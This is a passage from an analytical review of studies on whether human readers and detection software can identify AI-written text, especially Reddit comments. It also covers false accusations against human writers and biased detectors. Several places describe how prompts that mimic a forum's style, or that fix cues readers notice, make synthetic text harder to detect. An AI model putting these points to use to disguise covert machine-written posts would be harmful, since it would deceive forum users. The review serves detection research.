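This result suggests that a coached reader can still recognise text from recent models, but it comes from one student, and nobody took the same test without the coaching. The summary also drew on the same collection of papers as the test, so the advice may have fitted these introductions unusually well. Half of the synthetic introductions came from a prompt that explained the scheme to the model, which made them more rigid. The student caught all 30 of those and 24 of the 30 produced with an ordinary prompt.

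Software that explains its verdicts might teach the same kind of skill more cheaply. For *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) trained a detector to point out specific evidence in a text, partly using comments by Russell's readers. A panel of five language models preferred the detector's explanations to the human ones in 72% of comparisons. No people took part in that evaluation, so it is unknown whether anyone would learn to detect machine-written text from them. When Creo and Ranganath examined some of the detector's failures themselves, in many cases they found no specific sign of whether a person or a machine had written the text.

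### From articles to comments

Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts. Several of their readers' clues don't apply to comments, which rarely quote an expert, mention a "Dr. Emily Carter" or open by setting a scene. Longer posts may still show some structural habits, such as the closing questions and thanks that Zheng's annotators noticed, but a comment of one or two sentences has almost no structure to analyse.

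Readers also have fewer chances to spot an overused word in a short text. The articles averaged about 730 words. For a rough calculation, suppose every word carries the same amount of independent evidence. Then d′, which measures how well a judge separates the two kinds of text, grows with the square root of the length. The average practised reader's d′ of about 2.7 on articles would shrink as follows for shorter texts.

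| Text | Length | d′ | Accuracy of an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article in Russell's study | 730 words | 2.7 | 91% |
| Median comment in the Zurich experiment | 226 words | 1.5 | 77% |
| Median SynthPAI comment | about 12 words | 0.35 | 57% |

Real evidence is less evenly spread than this estimate assumes, and a single stock phrase can give away a very short comment. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a practised reader could have done only a little better than the crowd workers who scored 52% on SynthPAI, but would have had a good chance of identifying the machine-written comments on r/changemyview.

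The closest thing to a direct test is the part of the pilot that used stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction. Reader 1 caught 96.7% of the synthetic stories, and the four unpractised readers caught 62.5% on average. The paper's table also lists a false alarm rate of 93.3% for reader 1, but that column probably shows the share of human stories each reader recognised correctly, in which case reader 1 was right 95% of the time overall. If the column did show false alarms, reader 1 would have called nearly everything machine-written and all four unpractised readers would have scored below chance, yet the paper's text describes the unpractised readers as doing better on stories than on articles.

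Even on that reading, the test was easy, because the human authors wrote in capitals, swore and shortened "you" to "u", and nobody had told the model to do the same. Anyone running a covert campaign would presumably tell the model to match the forum's style.

Another obstacle is that synthetic comments are rare on a real forum. On r/changemyview during the Zurich experiment, about 14 of the 7,000 daily comments were synthetic. A reader who judged comments as well as the average practised reader judged articles would catch 12 of them and wrongly accuse about 390 people a day. The full panel made no false accusations in 150 human articles, but its true rate could still be as high as 2%, which would mean about 140 false accusations a day on the forum. Practised readers are therefore much better suited to checking an account already under suspicion than to screening a whole forum.

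Reddit users are already being falsely accused of posting machine-written comments. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes one user, Jenny Campbell, who had defended herself against roughly a dozen such accusations in five months. The first came after she answered someone's mental health question with a careful reply of about three paragraphs that began and ended with an affirmation. She has since stopped using em dashes and started making deliberate mistakes in her writing.

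If many people do the same, the features that practised readers associate with human writing will become less reliable. Machine writing is changing too. Alex Reinhart, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who compared human and machine style, told the programme that some of the patterns he found in earlier versions of ChatGPT had shrunk or disappeared in later ones. Reader 3's sharp drop in performance within a single study shows how quickly a reader's habits can go out of date.

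### Does it help to know the subject?

Evidence from other fields suggests that domain experts, such as long-standing members of a forum, benefit only a little from knowing the subject. In the studies that Ramos reviewed, spine surgeons could not tell which job applicants' personal statements a model had written, and experienced running coaches often could not tell who had written a training plan, though these studies had only eight and six judges respectively. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did no better than chance on research abstracts. University lecturers did somewhat better with extracts in the style of German theses. The 63 lecturers recognised 57% of the synthetic extracts and 64% of the human ones, so their hit rate was 21 points above their false alarm rate.

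Familiarity with social media may not help either. In Chein and colleagues' study, people who used it heavily were more likely to mistake machine-written text for human writing. But the study did not measure how well people knew a particular community, which a forum regular might know far better than a casual user does.

The comparison closest to online comments involves therapists. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took questions from Counsel Chat, a public message board where licensed therapists answer people's questions. They collected new answers to the same questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, without giving the models any special instructions about style. In late 2024 and early 2025, 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists each read three questions, along with a therapist's answer and a model's answer to each. They first rated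 the answers without being told that a model might have written any of them, then marked on a five-point scale how much they agreed that an AI had written each one.

Both groups generally gave the models' answers higher ratings for clarity, support and respect. Users who could tell the authors apart rated the answers much as the other users did.

Participants identified both authors correctly in about 45% to 60% of cases. The researchers compare this with the 16% expected from picking points on the scale at random, since two of the five points count as correct for each answer (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). That baseline is too low, because someone who assumed that each question had one human and one machine answer, and tossed a coin to decide which was which, would be right half the time. Not everyone reasoned like that, since some participants attributed both answers to the same kind of author and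 about 10% were unsure. The participants probably had some ability to tell the answers apart, but much less than the gap between 16% and 60% suggests.

The therapists had no obvious advantage over the users, even though the answers were about their own profession. But there were only 23 therapists, each judging three questions, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

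Both groups also overlooked length, although the models' answers were much longer than the therapists'. The effect sizes in the paper imply that a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer was longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time. The figure for Llama was almost the same, and for Gemini it was 83%. Someone with no knowledge of therapy would probably have beaten the therapists by calling the longer answer in each pair machine-written.

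## The case that the differences are real but readers look for the wrong ones

The users and therapists who judged by something other than the length of the chatbots' answers missed a useful clue. If readers often do this, their low scores don't show that synthetic text is indistinguishable from human text, and they could improve by looking for different things. To test this, researchers have to measure which features separate the texts and compare them with the features readers respond to.

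### What readers of personal profiles relied on

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman made such a comparison in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023, first posted in 2022). They collected profiles that people had written for job-hunting, dating and letting out rooms, and trained customised language models of GPT-3's generation to write similar ones. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read a total of 7,600 profiles and said which ones they thought a machine had written.

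In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Trying harder made little difference. People who earned money for correct answers about dating profiles scored 51.6%, and people who learned after each job profile whether they had been right scored 51.2%. (Feedback did much more for Milička's Czech readers, but they compared two texts at a time.)

Yet participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa was 0.07), so they weren't guessing at random. If people call about half of the profiles machine-written, this kappa means that two of them agree on roughly 53.5% of profiles instead of 50%. Accuracy of 52% would account for almost none of that extra agreement. Jakesch and colleagues therefore concluded that participants shared some beliefs about how machines write, and that these beliefs were mostly wrong. But the kappa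 is very low, so shared beliefs explain only a small part of the answers.

To find out what the beliefs were, the researchers asked participants to explain one of their judgements. About 40% of the explanations mentioned content, such as family or life experiences, which participants took as a sign of a human author. Another 28% mentioned grammar and 24% mentioned tone. People are often mistaken about why they made a decision, so the researchers also measured features of the profiles and tested which ones correlated with participants answering "machine" and which correlated with a machine having written the profile.

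Software could not measure some of these features reliably, so 1,300 other crowd workers marked profiles as nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without having to say who wrote them. They marked 13.6% of the synthetic profiles as nonsensical, compared with 9.6% of the human ones, and 12.7% as repetitive, compared with 7.1%. They marked fewer of the synthetic profiles as ungrammatical, 14.8% compared with 19.6% of the human ones.

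Participants in the main experiments used the first two differences, repetition and nonsense, but only weakly. Repetition raised the odds that they answered "machine" by 8%, but it raised the odds that a machine had written the profile by 47%. For nonsense, the figures were 10.5% and 23%. Grammatical mistakes made participants slightly more likely to suspect a machine, although profiles with mistakes were more often human. They also suspected long words and unusual word pairs, which were more common in the human profiles. First-person writing and talk of family made them more likely to answer "human", but neither indicated who had written the profile.

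The bad cues seem to have lowered readers' accuracy only slightly. Jakesch and colleagues built a simple rule that classified a profile as synthetic if at least one in three crowd workers had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, against 51.7% for the participants, but it pooled the opinions of two or three people for each profile. Based on the percentages above, one worker's marks would separate the two kinds of profile by at most about ten points, which gives an accuracy of no more than 55% in an evenly split test. A lone reader who dropped every bad cue would therefore have gained about three points. The profiles did contain evidence that readers missed, but these crowd workers could see little of it.

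The team's last three experiments provide stronger evidence. The researchers trained software to predict which profiles people would think were human. It was right only about 58% of the time, but that was enough to produce a set of synthetic profiles that matched readers' beliefs about how humans write. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. On an even mix of the two kinds, they would have been right about 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

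Readers with no evidence to go on would score about 50%, so a score clearly below that suggests these readers were responding to real features of the text and drawing the wrong conclusion. Something similar may happen without deliberate selection. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a poetry study in which readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

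Any model can be used to exploit such beliefs, for example by having it mention a grandmother. The useful cues have probably become outdated faster than the bad ones. Current models seldom write nonsense, so a reader who looked for it today would catch very little machine-written text.

### Contradictory reasons

Participants in Jakesch's study had trouble using grammar as a cue, partly because they disagreed about what mistakes meant. Some thought errors showed a poor machine, and others a fallible human. Some students in *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) likewise associated mistakes with AI, while others took a lack of mistakes as a sign of AI.

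Disagreement about what a cue means helps explain how readers can hold firm views and still barely agree as a group. If half of them count a spelling mistake as evidence of a machine and the other half count it as evidence of a person, spelling mistakes will have almost no average effect on their answers, even if each reader applies their own rule consistently.

Other reasons are impossible to check. *Contextuality and Contradictions* also describes the evidence members of online communities cite when they call a text AI-generated. They mention specific features such as the em dash, and sometimes information from outside the text. But they also call the text "AI-y" or "soulless", or say that it "just doesn't seem right". Someone with long practice might say the same about a correct impression they can't put into words, but others can't distinguish it from a mistaken one unless they know how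 often that person is right.

### Who gets accused online

Participants in these experiments had to judge every text, whereas people who accuse others of using AI on a forum choose their targets. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, studied such accusations in 25 million comments on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News from 2023 to 2026. They used a language model to assess 7,500 possible accusations and coded 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was trying to do.

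Over that period, the share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites. "Slop", a term for low-quality machine-made content, accounted for 94% of the insults. To check whether people had become more suspicious of everything, Miklian and Katsos also tracked older words for fake commenters, such as "shill" and "astroturf", but use of those words did not increase in the same way.

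They then compared comments that had drawn an accusation with similar comments that had not. The accused comments did not have more of the features that statistically separate AI text from human text, though they should have if accusers were picking up on machine-like writing. Among human-written comments, those features did not predict which ones people accused.

It is hard to be certain that a person wrote any given comment from those years, but this probably doesn't undermine the result. If some of the accused comments were synthetic, they should have made the accused group look more machine-like, and the comparison still found no link. But the comparison could have missed a link because it included too few comments or didn't measure the features accusers notice. For instance, an accuser might have looked at the account's history, which no measurement of the prose would pick up.

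Miklian and Katsos explain their finding with signalling theory, the study of how people judge qualities they can't observe directly. Good prose used to take effort, so readers could treat it as a sign that the writer had thought about the subject. Now that anyone can produce it with little effort, they argue, readers accuse each other of using AI to police who belongs in the conversation, whether or not the accusation is accurate. On this account, better detection software wouldn't stop the accusations.

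Jenny Campbell's experience fits parts of this account. In an online comment that WHYY quotes, she wrote that people accuse her of being AI whenever she types out "something intelligent". Her accusers seldom gave a reason. Campbell is deaf and struggled to communicate as a child, so writing became her main way of expressing herself. She suspects that people accuse her because she writes well.

"Slop" may also be a complaint about quality. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), annotators marked passages of a human-written news article as wordy, vague or repetitive. They also marked signs that a human had written it, mostly in other passages, though one passage got both labels. A commenter who calls a rambling post slop could therefore be right that it is badly written but mistaken in thinking a machine wrote it.

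Some accusations may still be well founded. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* looks at Amazon reviews that accuse books about AI of being machine-written. Readers of such books are more likely than most people to use language models for writing, so some of them may have the skill that Russell's panel had. But the reviews alone can't show whether these readers recognised machine writing or imagined it.

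### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured how often "rather than" appears in human and synthetic text and recorded how readers reacted to it. In papers on language technology, the rate rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 (4,744 papers) to 0.99 in 2026 (1,821 papers), more than seven times the earlier rate.

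They also gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and had them write the rest. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, about 18 times as often as the original papers. The older GPT-4o used it 0.08 times, slightly less than the originals. Three recent Claude models fell in between, at 0.7 to 0.9 on a smaller set of papers from the same year. A reader who learned to suspect the phrase from GPT-6-sol's writing would therefore not be able to use it to identify GPT-4o's.

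Models may overuse "rather than" because developers train them to please people. In a common method, raters choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce more of what they choose. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined two collections of these human choices. After adjusting for length, they found that an answer containing "rather than" had 37% higher odds of being chosen in one collection and 24% higher odds in the other. Raters seem to have rewarded the phrase in single answers, where it can sound careful, though it becomes tiresome across whole papers. But an open model called Tülu 3, also trained on preferences, rarely used the phrase at any stage of its training, so preference training alone evidently doesn't produce the habit.

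Two of the researchers tested how the phrase affects judgements of authorship. They read three-sentence passages with nothing highlighted and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. Among passages from 2026 papers, one researcher leaned towards "machine" for 73% of those with the phrase and 34% of those without it. The other did so for 50% and 17%.

The annotators' expectations could explain part of that gap, because both knew the study's hypotheses and each had already labelled hundreds of uses of "rather than" as annoying or acceptable. The team therefore gave a larger set of passages to two colleagues who did not know the hypotheses. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of passages judged machine-written, first for passages with the phrase and then for those without it.

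| Reader | 2019 papers | 2026 papers | Papers written by GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator, knew the hypotheses | | 73% / 34% | |
| Second annotator, knew the hypotheses | | 50% / 17% | |
| First colleague, did not know them | 41% / 21% | 48% / 20% | 37% / 22% |
| Second colleague, did not know them | 24% / 11% | 46% / 25% | 43% / 22% |

Both colleagues were still about twice as suspicious of passages containing "rather than", even in papers from 2019, before researchers commonly wrote with language models. They had done other work on such sentences for the same project, so the phrase may have been on their minds, but they had less reason than the annotators to look for it.

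Neither colleague could tell the GPT passages from the 2019 ones better than chance. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that readers now act on the phrase whether or not it is reliable. But the researchers had deliberately chosen passages containing the phrase from both kinds of paper, so its presence could not help anyone separate them. It would help in ordinary text, because GPT-6-sol uses it much more often than writers did in 2019.

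Even then, the phrase would help only occasionally. At the rates above, and assuming about 75 words per three-sentence passage, it would appear in roughly 14% of GPT-6-sol's passages and under 1% of passages from 2019. Someone who relied on it alone would rarely mistake a human passage for a synthetic one but would miss six out of seven synthetic passages, for an accuracy of about 57%. The phrase would hardly ever appear in a comment of a dozen words.

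The phrase "rather than" is also becoming a weaker sign of machine writing as it becomes more common in people's own papers. When GPT-6-sol wrote from the titles and abstracts of 2026 papers, it used the phrase only about twice as often as the published versions did. Many of the human authors had probably used a model, and others may have picked up the habit from reading.

No one in this study counted the phrase in online comments, but the pattern evidently extends beyond research papers. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a comparison of web articles in which GPT-6 Astra used a wider set of such contrasts, including "not just" and "not simply", about 12 times as often as people did.

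### Signs from nine languages

Readers who usually judge correctly might be better guides to the signs that matter. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) recruited 19 such readers, all language-technology researchers or students with experience of machine-written text. These readers judged nearly 9,000 examples in their native languages, with an average accuracy of 87.6%. The examples came from 16 collections in nine languages, and the models that wrote the machine text included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

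Most tests showed readers a human text and a synthetic one side by side, which is easier than judging one text alone. Five practised readers compared human answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with GPT-4o's, and each scored at least 99%. Zhihu answers are probably the closest thing in the study to long forum posts.

Arabic tweets gave the opposite result. One person judged 900 tweets one at a time, in four dialects, and was right about 50.1% of them. GPT-4o or Qwen2 wrote two-thirds of the tweets, so calling every tweet machine-written would have scored 67%. The results for each dialect imply that the reader labelled about 43% of the machine-written tweets and about 36% of the human ones as machine-written, which suggests a little skill and a strong reluctance to say "machine".

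In the Levantine dialect, the reader suspected 31% of the human tweets of being machine-written, but only 15% of GPT-4o's. Jakesch's team had deliberately produced the same pattern, with synthetic text that seemed more human than text people wrote. With 75 tweets of each kind, and several dialects and models to compare, the difference could also be due to chance. The researchers in the tweet study had made the test harder by removing usernames and tidying the human tweets into sentences, which would have erased some of the signs a reader sees on the real site.

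Wang and colleagues cite better detection results for English comments by GPT-3.5, an older model. Chein's 203 participants were right about 78% of social media comments but only 57% of news texts. In another study, six people experienced with language models averaged 77% on Reddit answers, though individual scores ranged from 41% to 94%. Evidently, readers could often detect even short, informal text when the model had not learned how people write online.

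The annotators in the multilingual study reported five signs that held across languages. Human texts were more concrete, with names, dates, figures and links, while model texts were more general. The models also missed cultural and religious nuances. Human texts varied more in length, structure and mood. Models used more bullet points and headings, while human texts had more typos, grammatical mistakes and hashtags. Some models also inserted words from another language, such as Chinese words in a Japanese text.

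These signs deserve more trust than those in Jakesch's study because the people who reported them were usually right. But they are still impressions, and Wang and colleagues did not check them by counting names or hashtags. They also note that the formatting difference may come partly from how the human texts were collected and converted, since copying a page into plain text can remove its bullet points.

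The team then asked the annotators to write new prompts to correct the faults they had noticed. The annotators' average accuracy on the new texts, which covered 13 of the collections, was 72.5%. With these prompts, the models included more names and dates, but cultural detail and natural variation in length were harder to fix.

The annotators had associated hashtags with human writing, but the revised Arabic tweets often ended with irrelevant ones, which the annotators took as an obvious sign of a machine. A reader who had memorised "hashtags mean human" would have mistaken those tweets for human writing.

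### The signs compared

The following table sets readers' beliefs against the evidence for each sign. The figures from Jakesch's profiles describe models from about 2022.

| Sign | What readers take it to mean | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Machine | Correct for the profiles studied by Jakesch and colleagues, but much less useful now |
| Repetition | Machine | Correct for the same profiles, and stronger than readers assumed |
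| Grammatical mistakes | Machine to some readers, human to others | More common in the human profiles |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | Machine | More common in the human profiles |
| First-person writing, family stories | Human | No measurable difference in the profiles |
| Stock AI vocabulary | Machine, to practised readers | Rose sharply in research abstracts after ChatGPT, though some words have since declined |
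| "Rather than" | Machine | Correct for GPT-6-sol compared with papers from 2019, wrong for GPT-4o, according to Zamaraeva and colleagues |
| Few names, dates or figures | Machine | Reported by accurate readers, but not measured by Wang and colleagues |
| Bullet points and headings | Machine | Not measured, and possibly exaggerated by the way the human texts were collected |
| No hashtags or typos | Machine | Not measured, and easy to reverse with a prompt |
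| Politeness, no slang or swearing | Machine | Named by readers of Reddit conversations in *The Collective Turing Test*, but not measured there |

Most of the rows with measurements describe profiles or research papers. Few of the signs people mention for comments have comparable support, so a list of giveaways for Reddit would rest largely on readers' impressions. Grammatical mistakes are the most consistent sign of a human writer, both in Jakesch's measurements and in the judgments of the multilingual annotators and Russell's practised readers. They are also among the easiest signs to fake, and Zheng's team did so by adding typos to synthetic posts.

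### What software can detect

Software can use differences that no reader would notice. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, uses a language model to calculate how probable each word of a text is, and compares that with the other words the model might have chosen. Machine-written text tends to consist of words that are unusually probable by this measure. A person may sense that a comment is bland, but can't do that calculation. Jakesch and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that some methods for making text more convincing to people leave statistical traces that help software identify it.

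Another method uses embeddings, which are lists of hundreds of numbers that a model assigns to texts. The numbers serve as coordinates, and texts that are similar by the model's measure lie close together. Reddit comments by GPT-4 that looked real have still separated from human comments in this space.

That supports the claim that differences exist even when people can't see them. Software may still misidentify some comments, because two large collections can have different centres and overlap a great deal. The map also doesn't show what separates the two collections. If the synthetic comments covered a narrower range of subjects, they could cluster together even if they matched human style perfectly.

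General-purpose models have also become good detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* found that the strongest models of late 2026 matched software trained specifically for the task. The texts averaged 751 words, close to the length of the articles Russell's readers judged. A comment of a dozen words would give these models far less evidence.

Better prompts can make synthetic text harder for both people and software to detect. Wang and colleagues ran 26 automatic detection methods on their original synthetic texts and on texts from the improved prompts, and 19 of the methods were less accurate on the improved texts. The new prompts addressed only faults that human readers could see, but they apparently also changed some of the patterns the software relied on.

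False alarms are a more serious problem on forums, where people still write most of the comments. Comments posted before chatbots existed make a useful test, because any alarm they trigger is false. An audit presented in 2026 at ICWSM, an academic conference on social media, found that detectors raised many false alarms on old political comments. A detector that works well on essays may not be safe to use on a heated thread.

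The errors may also affect some writers more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that a detector designed for GPT-2, a model from 2019, flagged less than 2% of about 60,000 Reddit posts, but a significantly higher share of those by people who were probably autistic. The reason is unclear, because the features of these people's writing did not closely match those usually attributed to AI. The low overall rate is not very reassuring, since a detector built for such an old model may miss most current synthetic text.

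Unreliable detectors can still be useful for measuring trends. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* compares comments in communities where people ask for information with those in others, before and after ChatGPT's release. If a detector wrongly flags the same share of human comments in both groups, those errors largely cancel out. By this method, machine-written comments in the informational communities fell by an estimated 5.7% relative to the others, with a margin of error from 0.7% to 11.2%.

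Fast-DetectGPT might still have missed a rise in comments written by models other than GPT-4o, but a second detector found no meaningful change, which makes a large undetected rise less likely. Neither result would justify accusing any particular commenter of using AI.

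## Expert judgements of rewritten Reddit comments, and why the topic matters

Few studies have tested domain experts on online comments. In one, Park and colleagues showed rewritten Reddit comments to people who knew the forums the comments came from. Overall, these judges mistook half of the synthetic comments for human ones, but the share was 13% in politics and 78% in both science and finance.

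### Changing one norm at a time

The study was mainly about the unwritten rules of online communities, such as how much sarcasm a forum tolerates. Votes alone cannot reveal these rules, because a sarcastic comment may be popular for its timing or its content. Park and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each comment so that, ideally, only one quality changed, and compared the votes another model predicted for the two versions. In their example, "ty!" becomes "thank you", which is more formal but expresses the same gratitude.

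Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, rewrote the comments. Given a comment and the title of its post, it wrote five versions for each of six norms: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. For supportiveness, the versions ran from "very toxic" to "very supportive". The prompt asked for natural Reddit writing of an average standard and allowed some errors of the kind people make. The team used 50,000 comments from each of 13 subreddits (Reddit's forums).

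Automatic filters then removed about a third of the rewrites. They discarded refusals, exact copies, leftover phrases such as "My answer:" and rewrites that had drifted too far from the original meaning. Another filter discarded rewrites whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text, was more than one standard deviation from the average for the originals. That average was 2,747 and the standard deviation was 6,860, so the lower limit was below zero and the filter could remove garbled comments but not bland, predictable ones.

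The rewriting usually changed the comments in the way the team intended. In a check of 1,560 pairs, GPT-4o's judgements matched the intended change 90% of the time. Scores from the team's own model matched it 80% of the time overall, but only 64% for sarcasm.

### What the experts saw

The 13 subreddits covered four topics:

- gender: r/askmen, r/askwomen and r/asktransgender
- politics: r/democrats, r/republican and r/libertarian
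- science: r/askscience, r/asksciencediscussion and r/shittyaskscience
- finance: r/stocks, r/pennystocks, r/wallstreetbets and r/wallstreetbetsnew

For each topic, three people familiar with its subreddits judged five pairs of comments per subreddit, each pair made up of an original and one rewrite. This produced 195 judgements of originals and 195 of rewrites. The three experts on a topic presumably judged the same pairs, which would make 65 pairs in total. Finance accounted for 60 judgements of each kind, and each of the other three topics for 45. There were between three and twelve experts, depending on whether anyone judged more than one topic.

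The judges were domain experts, but Park and colleagues do not report their experience with language models. It is also unclear how well the judges knew the forums. The politics judges were told to spend at least ten minutes browsing the three subreddits before starting, which regular users would hardly need to do.

The judges first saw the post and one of the two comments. They said whether a human or a machine had written the comment, how fluent it was, and whether it could appear in that subreddit, given the community's style and general "vibe". They then saw the other comment, and also rated how similar the two were in meaning. Under the instructions, they had 45 minutes to an hour for 15 to 20 pairs, or about three minutes per pair.

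Judges knew that a machine might have written one of the comments, but they evidently did not have to call one human and the other synthetic. The share of originals called human and the share of synthetic comments called human add up to 131%, when a forced choice would have made them add up to 100%.

### Half of the synthetic comments passed

| Judgement | Originals | Synthetic comments |
|---|---|---|
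| Somewhat or very fluent | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Written by a human | 81.0% | 50.0% |
| Could appear in the subreddit | 91.0% | 71.3% |

The judges also rated 86% of the pairs as at least roughly equivalent in meaning.

The judges did better than chance, calling 50% of the synthetic comments machine-written but only 19% of the originals. These rates give an accuracy of about 65% and a d′ of 0.88. Park and colleagues take the 50% as evidence that much of the synthetic text seems natural.

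If all 195 judgements were independent, the 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because three people judged each pair and may have made the same mistakes. If the three had always agreed, there would be only 65 independent answers and the margin would be about 12 points. Even then, the difference between 50% and 81% would be too large to explain by chance.

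A more serious problem is that the pooled authorship figures do not match the figures for the four topics. If the topic figures are weighted by the number of judgements, the judges called 69% of the originals and 55% of the synthetic comments human. Their accuracy would then fall to 57% and their d′ to about 0.37. The pooled results for fluency, suitability and meaning match their topic figures, so the error seems to be limited to authorship.

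Judges said that 9% of the original comments could not appear in the subreddit, although all of them had appeared there. A perfect imitation might therefore score about 91% for suitability, and the synthetic comments scored 20 points lower than that.

### Experts on politics and experts on science

| Topic | Originals called human | Synthetic comments called human | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
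|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96% | 43% | 57% | 4% | 77% |
| Politics | 73% | 13% | 87% | 27% | 80% |
| Science | 75% | 78% | 22% | 25% | 49% |
| Finance | 42% | 78% | 22% | 58% | 32% |

The clearest contrast is between the politics judges, who caught 87% of the synthetic comments, and the science judges, who caught 22%. The science judges were not simply more trusting, since both groups were about equally likely to mistake a real comment for a synthetic one.

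A figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points if all 45 judgements were independent, or about 25 points if only the 15 pairs were. The 65-point difference between politics and science is too large to be chance under either assumption. The smaller difference between politics and gender is much less certain.

Even the large difference may not be due to the topic, because each topic had only three judges. If the politics judges happened to work with chatbots every day and the science judges did not, that could produce the same difference. Separating the two explanations would require having the same people judge several topics, or using many more judges for each topic.

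The finance judges did much worse than guessing, calling 78% of the synthetic comments human and only 42% of the originals. Park and colleagues write that authorship was "indistinguishable" in science and finance. That description fits the science figures but not the finance ones, because judges who could not tell the comments apart would have called similar shares of both kinds human.

The finance judges may have relied on misleading signs, as the readers of Jakesch's selected profiles did. The error in the authorship results may also be in the finance figures. If the pooled figures and those for the other three topics are correct, the finance judges must have called about 80% of the originals and 62% of the synthetic comments human, which is somewhat better than guessing. Some of the originals may also have been automated, since the team took them from Reddit without checking that a person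 had written each one. This is speculation, but promotional bots would have an obvious reason to post on a forum about penny stocks.

### Fluent everywhere, suitable mostly in science

The other ratings of the synthetic comments help narrow down what the judges noticed.

| Topic | Very fluent | Somewhat or very fluent | Could appear in the subreddit | Completely equivalent in meaning to the original |
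|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80% | 96% | 67% | 16% |
| Politics | 87% | 96% | 58% | 13% |
| Science | 84% | 100% | 91% | 33% |
| Finance | 77% | 93% | 70% | 37% |

The political rewrites had the highest share of "very fluent" ratings but were the least likely to pass as human, so clumsy writing does not explain the differences in authorship judgements.

Suitability varied more between topics, and the order partly matches the authorship results, with science at the top and politics at the bottom. Judges may have suspected comments that seemed out of place, but that can't explain all the politics results. They called 58% of the political rewrites suitable and only 13% human, so they must have considered at least 45% both suitable and machine-written.

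The ratings for meaning suggest another explanation, which Park and colleagues do not discuss. The model fully preserved the meaning in about a third of the science and finance pairs, but in only about one in seven of the gender and politics pairs. It may have made fewer changes to the science and finance comments, leaving more of the human author's work in them. It may also have softened opinions about politics and gender, changing the meaning and leaving wording that the judges recognised.

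### The authors' explanation and what it leaves open

The team interviewed judges after the task and learned that "politically correct" wording was a strong sign of a machine. Along with the remark about science and finance, this is the only explanation in the paper. It is reasonable to infer that such wording would stand out in an argument about abortion or dating and would rarely appear in an answer about black holes or share prices. But the paper does not show how many judges mentioned it, or whether they were talking about politics, gender or both. (The reasons why models write cautiously are a separate question, concerning how developers train them.)

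A difference between topics could also have come from which rewrites the judges saw. Six norms with five levels each make 30 kinds of rewrite, so 65 pairs allow only about two of each. If the politics judges happened to see more "very polite" rewrites and the science judges saw more neutral ones, politics would have seemed easier for reasons unrelated to the topic. The results are not broken down by norm, so readers cannot check this.

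The filters are a less likely explanation because they kept similar shares of the rewrites on each topic. The published counts imply that they kept about 69% in science, 65% in politics and 62% in finance. Science and finance also had the highest and lowest shares, yet their synthetic comments passed as human equally often.

### How a topic can hide an author

A model's usual style should be less noticeable where people already write formally or cautiously. On r/WritingPrompts, Russell and colleagues found that the human stories were so informal that even unpractised readers noticed a difference. Similarly, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* reports that readers who received feedback did better when the machine's continuation of a text had moved from a more particular style to a more general one. If people writing about a topic already use a general style, there is less of a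 shift to notice.

However, formality does not explain the results of Park and colleagues very well. Their measurements suggest that the political subreddits value formal writing too, since predicted votes fell steeply as comments became more casual. If formal human writing made machine text harder to spot, politics should have been one of the harder topics. Meanwhile, a third of the science pairs came from r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience. People who posted on both wrote far less formally and politely on the parody, and with more humour and sarcasm. The finance pairs included comments from r/wallstreetbets, which is known for its profanity.

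Authorship can also be hard to detect when a topic has standard arguments. A physicist and a chatbot will explain why the sky is blue in much the same way, and advice to new investors to diversify varies little. Even Schnell's ideal detector would struggle with such text. This may be why the surgeons and running coaches in Ramos's review struggled, since application statements and training plans follow a familiar pattern.

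On some forums, readers also do not expect personal experience. Park and colleagues mention earlier research that found an unwritten rule against personal anecdotes on r/askscience, which also formally bans jokes and memes. An impersonal comment is normal there, but it might look suspicious on r/askwomen, where people ask one another about their lives, as impersonal writing did to Jakesch's participants.

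The last two explanations, standard arguments and missing experience, apply better to comments written from scratch than to rewrites. A rewrite keeps most of the original content, so it should differ mainly in its wording. The judges' remark about politically correct phrasing is therefore a more plausible explanation for this study.

### AI agents and people on the same subjects

Moltbook is a copy of Reddit, launched in January 2026, on which AI agents write the posts and comments. Researchers can use it to compare human and machine writing by topic without rewriting anything. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) compared 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook with 189,838 from Reddit. They used five communities that exist on both sites: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest, where people share things that trouble them.

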